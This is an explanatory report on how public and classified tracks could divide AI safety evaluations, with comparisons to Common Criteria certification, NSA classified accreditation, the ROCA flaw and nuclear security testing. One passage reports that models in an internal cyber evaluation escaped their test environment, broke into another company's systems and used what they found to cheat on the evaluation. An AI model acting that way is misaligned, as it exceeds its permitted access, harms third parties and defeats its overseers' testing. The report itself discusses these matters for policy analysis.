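# Public and classified tracks for AI safety standards

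## What would a public and a classified track for AI safety standards be?

Several governments now test advanced AI models for abilities that could help someone attack computer networks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Government institutes publish the methods and scores from some of this work, which anyone, including other governments, can build on, while other work is done in secret. A public track for AI safety standards would consist of the standards, test methods and results that anyone may read and that several countries can share. A classified track would hold the standards, tests and results that national law restricts to people with a security clearance.

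On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that examines advanced models, published results from its hardest cyberattack test to date, which illustrate the kind of information that public and classified tracks would divide. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, without human help and although AISI had planted no way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. AISI built the network with the US security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security architecture. The models began on a machine with a network connection and no login details. AISI gave them only the objective of recovering the stored,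 scrambled form of an administrator's password in the fictional company's research division.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI published these figures with an outline of the network and a long list of caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. For this one test, somebody had to decide who may see the network, who may know the level at which a model counts as dangerous, and who may learn whether a given model reached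 it. AISI made much of this information public. The United States chose to classify part of its own testing in June 2026, when the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.

### The vocabulary

A standard is an agreed written specification that different people can apply in the same way. It might specify how to run a test or what a product must withstand. AI testing has few mature standards. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance for automated tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European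 Union, published a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Both documents are voluntary guidance.

The Network defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". The tasks can be quiz questions or something much longer. A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time by having a model find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range such as Zero Energy is a whole practice network, where an attacker must string many steps together. The two can give quite different impressions of the same model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in spring 2026 the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level flag challenges. It completed an earlier, weakly defended range, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts.

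A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, which the model's skill alone does not establish. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno pictures a ladder on which every would-be attacker already has some rungs, such as money, training or materials. The evaluator wants to know whether the rungs a model adds let the attacker reach a point that was out of reach before, so the test has to specify an attacker. One study can also mislead if it makes a model look more worrying than the wider evidence does. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the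 internet, but a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing the multi-stage work itself.

Certification is a formal statement that a product met a published standard. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) uses the usual definition, from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, which is "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, leads to such certificates. AI safety has nothing comparable. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) described the science as "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Methods have improved since, but the Network's 2026 guide still doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it is hard to certify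 anything without agreement on what the results mean.

Accreditation has two meanings. For testing laboratories, the StandardsPortal *Glossary* defines it as an attestation that a body is competent to test, inspect or certify. In government security, it is a senior official's decision to authorise a particular system's operation and "explicitly accept the risk", according to a definition NIST takes from a US federal standard. The security meaning is the one that matters for secret testing. A certificate describes a product wherever it is installed, but an accrediting official is responsible for one installation and the information on it, and can refuse a certified product.

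Classification is a state's legal restriction on information whose release it judges harmful to national security. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the state grants after a background check, and normally a work reason as well. A document with an official marking can still be public. For example, the Network's guide is marked OFFICIAL on every page, and anyone can download it.

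### The six parts of an evaluation

It is more useful to consider secrecy separately for each part of an evaluation than for the test as a whole. The six parts are the threat it addresses, the method, the test items, the threshold, the result, and the decision that follows.

The threat is a description of who might do what with a model's help. For Zero Energy, it is roughly an intruder who can reach a well-defended company's network and wants control of its research systems. A description that brief is safe to publish. Fuller versions can be unsafe to publish because, as AISI noted, detailed work of this sort often needs "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors".

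The method specifies which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, whether its safeguards are on, and who or what marks the answers. These choices affect the score. On its ranges in the spring, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The same model would have looked less capable with a smaller allowance.

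Test items are the individual questions or problems. In a quiz they are the questions and answers, and in a range they are the machines, accounts and any flaws in the network.

The threshold is the test result at which a developer or government treats a model as dangerous enough to need special handling. In 2024, AISI said it aimed to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which results would cross it. Under the American order the threshold is classified, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order does not publicly define the models it covers.

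The result can be as short as "12 out of 12" or as long as a complete record of everything the model did. The Network advises testers to keep full logs, because no one can check what happened from summary figures alone. This is awkward for cyber tests, because the full log of a successful attack includes the steps used to carry it out.

The last step is deciding how to respond. After Zero Energy, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience. In other cases, a developer might strengthen a safeguard or hold back a release, or a government might ask for early access to the model.

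Each part can be public, shared in confidence with a limited circle, or classified. Some invented but plausible examples:

| Part | Public | Shared in confidence | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | General description of an intruder in a company network | A developer's records of attempted misuse | Intelligence on a particular group's plans |
| Method | Guide to prompts, tools and scoring | Set-up for one unreleased model | Techniques from a state's own hacking units |
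| Test items | Downloadable questions and answers | Questions that only the testing body holds | Tasks based on weapons data |
| Threshold | Pass mark in a company's safety policy | Draft pass mark under discussion with developers | Pass mark known only to cleared officials |
| Result | Success rate with error bars | Full logs for the model's developer | Findings on specific steps in weapon design |
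| Decision | Advice to all companies to update their defences | Request to a developer to repair a safeguard | Orders to the defenders of military networks |

With three settings for each of six parts, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible combinations, even without distinguishing degrees of secrecy or audiences. Many make no sense, such as a classified decision to warn the public, but enough remain that a proposal to "split" AI evaluations is hard to assess until its author names the parts.

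The parts are not fully independent either. Suppose a government publishes the scores of three models, 40, 55 and 70, but keeps the threshold secret. If it then visibly gives special handling only to the model that scored 70, anyone can work out that the threshold is probably above 55 and no higher than 70.

A country can also run a public test and a secret one on the same subject. On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the American order, AISI and its US counterpart at NIST released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists the success rates of Kimi K3 and other models, with 95% confidence intervals, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack.

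### State secrets, company secrets and held-out questions

Classification is only one reason part of a test may be kept from the public. Companies and benchmark makers have their own reasons, which have little to do with national security.

Commercial confidentiality protects a company's business. By Constantin's account, AISI finished four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model later that month. The score would have been valuable to a competitor on 13 November, but much less so by 1 December, when AISI published it. AISI said in 2024 that it guards such information by dividing its staff into groups with named lists and different access, and by using one code name for each main AI company and another for each round of pre-release testing. A government can impose such rules on unclassified material. The American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial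 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also treats classification and commercial confidentiality separately. One paragraph provides for classified benchmarking, and another provides for the confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms on which developers would give the government access to their models.

Benchmark makers hold back test items because a model trained on the questions may score higher than its ability warrants. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, so published questions can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce it. NIST runs a programme on this principle, and no one needs a security clearance to take part. NIST's *AITE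 Overview* explains that outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the system. One of the first tasks uses 10,000 trials in which a model helps to curate variants in the human genome.

Sometimes a tester most wants to keep its questions from the model's developer. A company that runs its model on its own servers could record whatever an outside evaluator types in, so AISI has asked for guarantees that developers will not log its tests. Testers can also have to guard against the model itself. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models obtained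 information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

These restrictions differ in who can lift them and who can be given access while they apply. A company can waive its own confidentiality or give an outside academic access under a nondisclosure agreement. A benchmark maker can show the questions to anyone it trusts not to train on them, and can publish the whole set once models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Only the state that classified material can decide to release it, and an expert without a clearance cannot see it. The same set of questions may fall under more than one restriction. Questions about a dangerous pathogen could be secret both because a state fears their misuse and because their maker wants next year's scores to be valid. If the state later declassified them, the maker would still want to withhold them.

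### Three broad options

A government could publish the whole evaluation, including the test items and threshold. Laboratories in any country could then repeat the test, and developers could prepare their models for it.

A government could classify the whole process of setting and applying a safety standard. Staff with security clearances would choose the threats, write the test questions, set the pass mark and read the scores. People outside would learn of a decision only from its effects, if at all.

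An agency could also split a single evaluation between the two tracks. It might publish the method and a general account of the threat, keep the test items secret, and release a summary of the result. The split could differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it could change over time, for example if the agency published an old threshold after replacing it.

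## How did Common Criteria and classified accreditation come to run side by side?

Computer security has had a public track and a classified track since the 1980s, and the same products now pass through both. For example, the maker of a virtual private network (VPN) gateway, which encrypts an office's traffic before it crosses the internet, can pay a laboratory to test it against published requirements and then use the resulting certificate in 33 countries. Before an American agency can send secrets through the gateway, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, must also approve the design that the gateway is part of, and a senior official must take responsibility for the particular installation.

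### From the Orange Book to Common Criteria

The US Department of Defense needed a way to judge whether a commercial computer could keep secret files from users without the right clearance. In 1983 its computer security centre, which the NSA ran, published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The criteria ranked systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, which required a formally verified design. Government staff evaluated products, and those that passed went on an Evaluated Products List. In the early 1990s the centre, by then renamed the National Computer Security Center, wrote a guideline to help defence programme managers buy commercial systems from the list. Anyone could read the criteria, even though their main purpose was to protect classified information.

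Each class in the Orange Book set both the security features a product needed and how carefully they had to be checked. A system in class B1 or above had to attach labels such as "secret" to its files and enforce rules that users could not override. That suited a defence ministry, but a bank might want very thorough checking without labels, which no class offered. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated features from checking in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) of 1991. A maker could write its own list of security claims, and evaluators graded their confidence in those claims on a scale up to E6.

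A company selling on both sides of the Atlantic now had to satisfy two systems. The North American and European agencies therefore merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. They also agreed to accept one another's certificates. The resulting Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) took its broader form in May 2000. It reached 33 members in December 2024, when Jordan and Belgium joined, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Both joined as "certificate consuming" members, which accept other countries' certificates but issue none of their own.

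### How the gateway gets its certificate

The gateway's maker usually starts from a protection profile, a published set of requirements for one type of product. It then writes a security target, which describes the part of its product that the laboratory will examine and the claims the maker makes about it. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) explains the next steps from the point of view of someone who evaluated network products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

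The laboratory examines only what the security target covers, so that document settles much of the evaluation before testing begins. If the maker writes that a company directory elsewhere on the network will handle logins, secure login is assumed rather than tested. Patel thinks each such choice may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance.

The maker chooses and pays a commercial laboratory that the national authorities have accredited. An evaluator there follows the maker's manual to put the gateway into the exact configuration under test, and sometimes has to do a factory reset because the manual is wrong. The evaluator then runs the tests that the profile prescribes. If the security target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, for example, the evaluator offers them to the gateway one at a time, watches the traffic, and may find that only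 nine work. Much of the job is causing errors on purpose, such as presenting the gateway with a broken chain of digital certificates to check that it refuses the connection for the right reason.

The evaluator also looks for vulnerabilities. In evaluations based on protection profiles, the evaluator must search public sources for known flaws and then try to exploit any potential flaws the search finds, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Buyers may imagine a more demanding test, with skilled attackers spending weeks on it.

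A national scheme reviews the laboratory's work. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which belongs to NSA. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, says NIAP oversees the evaluations, validates the results and certifies the products that pass. NIAP then adds them to its own Product Compliant List and to the international list.

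Common Criteria certification is only partly public. The scheme publishes the security target and a certification report, but the evaluation technical report, which holds the evidence for every verdict, stays confidential. This confidentiality mostly protects the maker's designs and the laboratory's client, and it applies even to products that no government would classify.

### Why governments recognise less than they certify

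The Common Criteria originally graded evaluations by seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). A higher level means the evaluator examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product has more security features.

| Level | Official description | General recognition under the 2000 CCRA | General recognition since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Yes | Yes |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Yes | Yes |
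| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Yes | No |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Yes | No |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | No | No |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | No | No |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | No | No |

On 8 September 2014, the members ratified a new version of the arrangement that cut general recognition from EAL4 to EAL2. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the new version covers certificates up to EAL2, with or without a check on how the maker repairs flaws. It also covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, one that several countries and companies wrote together, as long as the evaluation followed it strictly.

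According to the encyclopedia entry *IEC 15408*, a majority of the members had announced the change in a vision statement that also pointed away from assurance levels altogether. The middle levels were a problem because two laboratories could both issue an EAL4 certificate after doing rather different work. In evaluations graded by EAL, the maker writes the test plan, and the evaluator measures its coverage against the maker's own description of the product. The search for unknown flaws depends on the evaluator's skill and the time left. A foreign government can't see the confidential report, so it has little way of telling a deep EAL4 evaluation from a shallow one. A collaborative profile spells out the tests, so someone in another country can at least know what the laboratory did. The United States went further and stopped using EALs. It now requires every product of a given type to match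 the same profile exactly.

The arrangement also has an exception for national security. When a country is considering a product for a use that involves protecting classified information, "Participants may decline, in respect of that application only, to recognise a certificate," according to the text on the Common Criteria Portal.

The exception applies "in respect of that application only", so the certificate still stands for every other use of the product. If France certifies our gateway, a British ministry could refuse to rely on the certificate for a secret network, but under the arrangement Britain should still recognise it for a tax office. Governments could therefore join without giving up their classified requirements or disclosing them to the other members. The obligation is also soft, because members agree only that each "should" recognise the others' certificates, and the arrangement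 ranks below a treaty.

### The classified line

In the United States, NSA decides which cryptographic equipment may protect classified information, and the traditional label for equipment it approves is Type 1. The TACLANE family of network encryptors is a well-known example. These encryptors do roughly the same job as the VPN gateway but follow a different route to approval. Type 1 equipment is typically government off-the-shelf, meaning it is built for government customers, and NSA evaluates it. According to NSA's FAQ, NIAP does not evaluate government off-the-shelf products.

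The government also controls who can get such equipment. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for these systems across the US government, has a policy on releasing security products to American organisations outside the federal government, such as contractors, state governments and universities. One paragraph of the policy lists both devices that NSA has "evaluated and endorsed" and, separately, commercial products that have passed a public evaluation.

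Approved equipment still needs accreditation from what NSA calls an authorising official. Suppose two military bases have identical encryptors. One has guards, trained administrators and a locked equipment room, while the other wants to put its encryptor in a vehicle near a front line. The first base's official might approve the system and the second's might refuse, but the refusal would not imply a fault in the encryptor.

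For some years the two lines had little to do with each other. The US government then began to require the public certificate for products used in its most sensitive systems, known in law as *national security systems*, which handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence and military command. A Pentagon press release, *New Policy on Commercial Security Products Announced* (2000), told agencies to prefer evaluated commercial security products for these systems from January 2001. It also announced a further phase for July 2002, which made evaluation mandatory. The requirement was evidently hard to meet, because CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003) had to include procedures for deferring compliance.

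The successor policy, CNSSP 11, is still in force, and a revised version took effect on 28 February 2025, according to *CNSSP-11*, a page by Ampex, which sells data systems to the military. The policy requires agency heads to choose commercial products for national security systems from NIAP's list. NSA suggests wording for contracts. If a suitable profile exists but the product a programme wants has never passed an evaluation against it, the programme is to tell the maker to have the product evaluated.

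By the 2000s, our gateway needed a public Common Criteria certificate before it could be installed in a secret network's equipment room. Even with the certificate, it couldn't be the only device encrypting secret data that left the building.

### Two commercial gateways around one secret

Type 1 equipment was slow to reach users, and NSA responded with Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), a programme that protects classified data with layers of ordinary commercial products. On an archived page from 2012, NSA promised systems that agencies could field "in months, not years". In a memorandum that year, CNSS defined an NSA-approved commercial solution as a combination of multiple commercial products. NSA (2023) reports that the national buying policy, since its revision in June 2013, has given preference to layered commercial products where they exist and meet the need.

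The gateway must first go through Common Criteria evaluation. CSfC makes some of a protection profile's optional requirements compulsory, so the maker must ask the laboratory to test those too. The maker then signs an agreement with NSA, which puts the gateway on the CSfC Components List.

An agency that needs to send classified data between two sites next takes a design from NSA. NSA's *Capability Packages* offers one for linking sites across an untrusted network, in a version dated 27 March 2026. The design uses two nested, independent encrypted tunnels. One device encrypts the data and a different device encrypts the result before it crosses the internet, so an attacker who breaks the outer layer finds only encrypted traffic.

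The benefit depends on the two layers being independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of holding a working flaw in any given model of gateway. If the flaws in two models are unrelated, the chance of holding both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is 20 times lower. If both gateways use the same faulty piece of software, the attacker needs only one flaw, and the chance is 5% again. NSA's rules therefore normally require the two layers to come from different manufacturers. A single manufacturer may supply both only if it documents how far the two products differ in their hardware, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and development teams, and persuades NSA that the code bases are significantly different.

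Responsibility is also split between NSA and the agency using the system. NSA's deputy national manager for national security systems accepts the risk in the published design. The agency's authorising official is responsible for ensuring that the installed system follows the design and keeps following it. The agency must also register the system with NSA.

Anyone can download the designs, and NSA invites comments on them. Each design also has a classified risk assessment, which US government customers can get through secure networks. In AI evaluation terms, the method is public and part of the threat analysis is secret. NSA evidently thinks the designs stay secure even if a foreign intelligence service reads exactly how the tunnels fit together, but it doesn't publish its own estimate of where each design is weakest.

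Under its own policy, NSA considers CSfC first for a customer. Type 1 equipment is still in use, however, and NSA continues to support customers who already use government-built equipment or have needs that nothing else can meet.

### Higher recognition inside Europe

European governments wanted to keep recognising one another's more demanding evaluations, especially of the chips in bank cards and passports. They had a separate agreement for this, named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). SOG-IS (1999) makes recognition depend on "agreed and publicly available" criteria and has an exception similar to the CCRA's. A later version covered certificates up to EAL4 in general and higher ones for a few types of product, mainly smart cards and similar devices. A few countries had very experienced laboratories in these fields and could judge each other's work.

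*Comparing certificates*, from sec-certs, records a 2025 German certificate for an Infineon security chip at EAL6, valid until July 2030 and recognised under SOG-IS, the European agreement. Under the CCRA's general rule, a country outside that agreement has to recognise such a certificate only up to EAL2.

The European Union is now replacing this arrangement between agencies with law. Its certification scheme based on Common Criteria, called EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". The regulation, in a copy hosted by Glama, requires evaluations to follow listed technical documents and protection profiles. A body that wants to depart from one of those documents must justify this to the national cybersecurity authority, which decides. The EU law behind the scheme leaves national security and defence to the member states, so the division between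 ordinary and classified uses remains.

Europe has its own classified track. The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2014) names the products that may protect EU secrets. The Council publishes the list on its website, so outsiders can see which products have been approved.

### What the certificates missed

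In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that a cryptographic library from the German chip maker Infineon produced weak keys, a flaw known as ROCA. The library had been in use since 2012 at the latest, in devices certified at EAL5 with additions. The researchers estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports and the security chips in laptops.

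The flaw lay in how the library chose prime numbers. A key for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method, contains a public number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who can recover p and q from N can impersonate the key's owner and read messages meant for that person. The method is safe only if p and q could be any of an enormous number of primes. Infineon's library, most likely to save time on a slow chip, built every prime in this form:

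p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a known number, the product of the first few dozen or more primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a were secret. In a 512-bit key, p is 256 bits long, but k had only 37 bits and a had 62, which left about 2⁹⁹ possibilities instead of the roughly 2²⁵⁶ there should be.

That is still far too many to try one by one. The researchers cut the number of guesses for a by choosing a smaller value for M that preserved the structure, and used a method of Don Coppersmith's to find the rest of the prime after each guess. They estimated that a 2048-bit key, the most common length at the time, would take a single processor core 100 years to break at worst and 50 years on average. An attacker can divide the work among many machines. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* also gives an average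 of about 50 processor-years, or one month with 600 processors. Weak keys could be identified in microseconds by testing the public number alone.

Without access to the library's code, Nemec and colleagues found odd statistical patterns in large numbers of keys that the cards had produced, and inferred from them how the library generated keys. A laboratory could have done the same with a card and enough time. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied only the compiled library, even for certification.

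Estonia's national identity card, which citizens could use to vote online, contained an affected chip. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs how the warning spread. An Austrian incident memo went to all EU members on 20 June 2017, but it named two other products and the company that had assembled them, not the maker of the chip. The Estonian government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before municipal elections.

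The public documents were more useful than the memo. Certificates for finished products often cite the certificates of the components inside. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that follows these citations, and it linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Even so, Estonia's card didn't turn up when they started from the products in the memo, because it used a different certified chip with the same library. To find it, someone had to realise that the products shared that library.

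ROCA was one of several flaws found in products sold as certified. Bernstein et al. had earlier recovered 184 keys made by government-issued smart cards with advertised certifications. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) described another flaw in Infineon's chips, this time in a different signature method, that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. An attacker needed a few minutes of physical access and expensive equipment to copy the secret key from a login token. The attack is much harder to carry out than ROCA, and Roche advised people to keep using the tokens. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by the German authorities needed new software and a new certificate.

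A few spectacular failures can't show how well certification works in general. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this by matching 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates to the main US database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (about 5%) and 274 of the archived ones (about 7%). Those figures are too low, because the software could connect only 684 certificates to any product record in the database. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, since products tend to get a record when somebody finds a flaw in them. The true share is somewhere in between, and the study can't narrow it much.

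About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of these may not have mattered, because the maker had patched them or the faulty part was outside the scope of the evaluation. That scope can favor the maker. The certification report for one network camera relied on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection.

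Products that were evaluated more strictly tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between a product's EAL and the average severity of its vulnerabilities was −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. For six of the nine more specific requirements examined, such as test coverage and vulnerability assessment, the correlation with severity ranged from −0.24 to −0.35. The number of vulnerabilities hardly changed with the EAL. Strict evaluation may not be the cause of the milder flaws, since companies that pay for it may also write better software. The comparison excluded smart cards, which have most of the highest certificates, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database.

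NSA doesn't publish its evaluations of Type 1 equipment or the flaws that turn up later, so nobody outside government can do the same calculations for it. The record of Common Criteria looks bad partly because it is public. It is not evidence that secret evaluation catches more or fewer flaws.

### Delay, patches and repeated work

Patel reports that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. NIAP has tried to shorten the wait by limiting its evaluations to 180 days, though NSA warns that evaluations in other countries may take longer. As early as 2006, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in *Information Assurance* that NIAP offered benefits but faced "considerable challenges".

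The expense continues after certification, because the certificate covers only one version of the gateway in one configuration. When the maker issues a security patch, the customer must either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep that version with a known vulnerability. Schemes have a quicker procedure for minor updates, but Patel finds that it is still slower than attackers. The procedure can also be opaque. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. In several others, a vulnerability was dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, and the reasoning was left in a confidential report.

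Despite these costs, recognition saves a lot of money for anyone who sells abroad. If one evaluation of the gateway cost $300,000 and ten governments each required their own, the maker would pay $3 million and have ten certificates to renew. With recognition, it pays for one evaluation and renews one certificate. Governments also gained, because they could buy modern commercial equipment with some evidence of its security and still make the final decisions about protecting their own secrets.

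Common Criteria evaluation and classified accreditation do some different work. An authorising official has to know who is likely to attack a particular American base and whether its administrators install updates, which a laboratory in Germany can't know. Work is wasted when a second body retests the same property because it can't see or won't accept the first body's evidence. Laboratories keep their steps, tools and results confidential, so an outsider can't repeat the work, and a product usually goes back to the same laboratory for its next evaluation. NIAP accepts foreign evaluations only if they used a protection profile that NIAP has approved, so a German gateway with an EAL4 certificate based on its maker's own security target would have to be evaluated again to get on the American list.

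CSfC removed some of this repetition by adding its extra requirements to the ordinary evaluation, so that one laboratory can test everything in a single visit. The evaluation can't be reused in the same way when two countries want to exchange classified data. Even if the gateways at both ends are the same model with the same certificate, recognised by both governments, NSA allows a CSfC link to a foreign partner only if the United States owns or operates every component.

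## How do nuclear and aviation security publish rules but keep test details secret?

Governments care how well other countries guard nuclear material and screen airline passengers, because stolen plutonium and bombs on aircraft can cross borders. They have agreed on published rules for both. Each state then tests for itself whether a particular power plant or airport could withstand an attack, and keeps most of the details secret.

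### A published rule and a secret attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes recommendations, known as INFCIRC/225, on protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. The recommendations don't bind states by themselves, but other rules refer to them. Under a US regulation that appears in FindLaw's *Physical security standards*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges whether another country protects nuclear material adequately. It relies partly on that government's written assurance that its protection is at least comparable to the published recommendations, and partly on visits and exchanges of information.

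The IAEA is revising its current recommendations, which date from 2011. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues that the new version should be specific enough for regulators and foreign reviewers to use as a benchmark, and should leave technical methods to lower-level guides, which the agency can update faster. The 2011 text deals only briefly with insiders, although according to NTI they took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known.

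The secret part of the system starts with the *design basis threat*, a description of the attacker that a plant must be able to repel. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the idea entered INFCIRC/225 in the 1999 revision. The IAEA publishes a step-by-step guide to writing a design basis threat. National authorities collect intelligence, police information and incident reports, and discard whatever isn't credible. They describe the remaining adversaries by motivation, intention and capability, which includes their numbers, weapons, computer skills and any help from inside the plant. The authorities then decide which threats the plant's operator must handle alone. The others are "beyond the design basis", and the state must plan for them with the operator's help.

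Suppose a state's intelligence services think an attack by four people with rifles is plausible and one by forty people with mortars is conceivable. The state might make the operator responsible for stopping the smaller attack and the army responsible for stopping the larger one. The operator receives the description of the four attackers, works out how they might attack its site, and designs its defences to stop them.

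The IAEA guide includes a model design basis threat in an appendix, but it recommends that states protect real ones as sensitive information. Attackers who knew that a plant had prepared for four people could bring eight. But secrecy also prevents the public from seeing how much protection the state decided was too expensive. That is a political choice, since states have to balance caution against cost, and operators may comment on what a more demanding threat would cost them.

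Outsiders can still argue about the broad categories of threat. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) writes that the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after the September 11 attacks but never required plants to defend against jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and has pressed for stricter rules for more than two decades.

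### Foreign reviewers, by invitation

A state that wants an outside opinion can ask the IAEA for a mission from its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, a team of foreign experts compares the state's practices with international agreements and the agency's guidance. The team always reviews the country's laws and regulations, but it visits facilities or examines transport and computer security only if the host asks. The experts reach their conclusions by consensus and do not give a pass or fail grade.

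More than 60 countries have hosted IPPAS missions since the first ones, to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, according to IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). The hundredth mission went to Zambia in 2023. Confidentiality probably makes countries more willing to host missions, because a government has less to fear from a critical report that only it will read.

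The host government decides who else sees an IAEA mission report. The IAEA's *Follow-up Mission Report*, on a 2012 visit to the Netherlands, has "Copy 3 of 3" on its cover and an instruction to hand it over only in exchange for a signature, but anyone can now read it on the Dutch government's website for official publications. Australia published its own report with sensitive passages blacked out, and its Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade says Hungary and Canada had also posted theirs. Readers could learn that seven experts made nine recommendations and 23 suggestions to Australia and identified eight good practices.

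The IAEA also collects good practices from the missions, with the hosts' permission. Its database holds more than 500, but only government-designated contacts can use it. A public IAEA booklet presents 100 practices from the first 100 missions. Guard commanders can therefore learn from other countries' solutions without seeing the weaknesses that prompted them.

Governments could adapt this kind of peer review for AI tests, but it depends on the host's cooperation. A state that suspects its plants are badly protected can decline to invite reviewers, or let them examine only its regulations.

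### Mock attacks on American plants

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors first walked round the site, counted the defenders and studied their positions. They played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at suspected weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

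During an exercise, a mock attacking force tried to reach the plant's safety equipment. The attackers won if they simulated destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear simulated bullets and explosives. The plant kept a separate guard force on duty throughout in case of a real attack.

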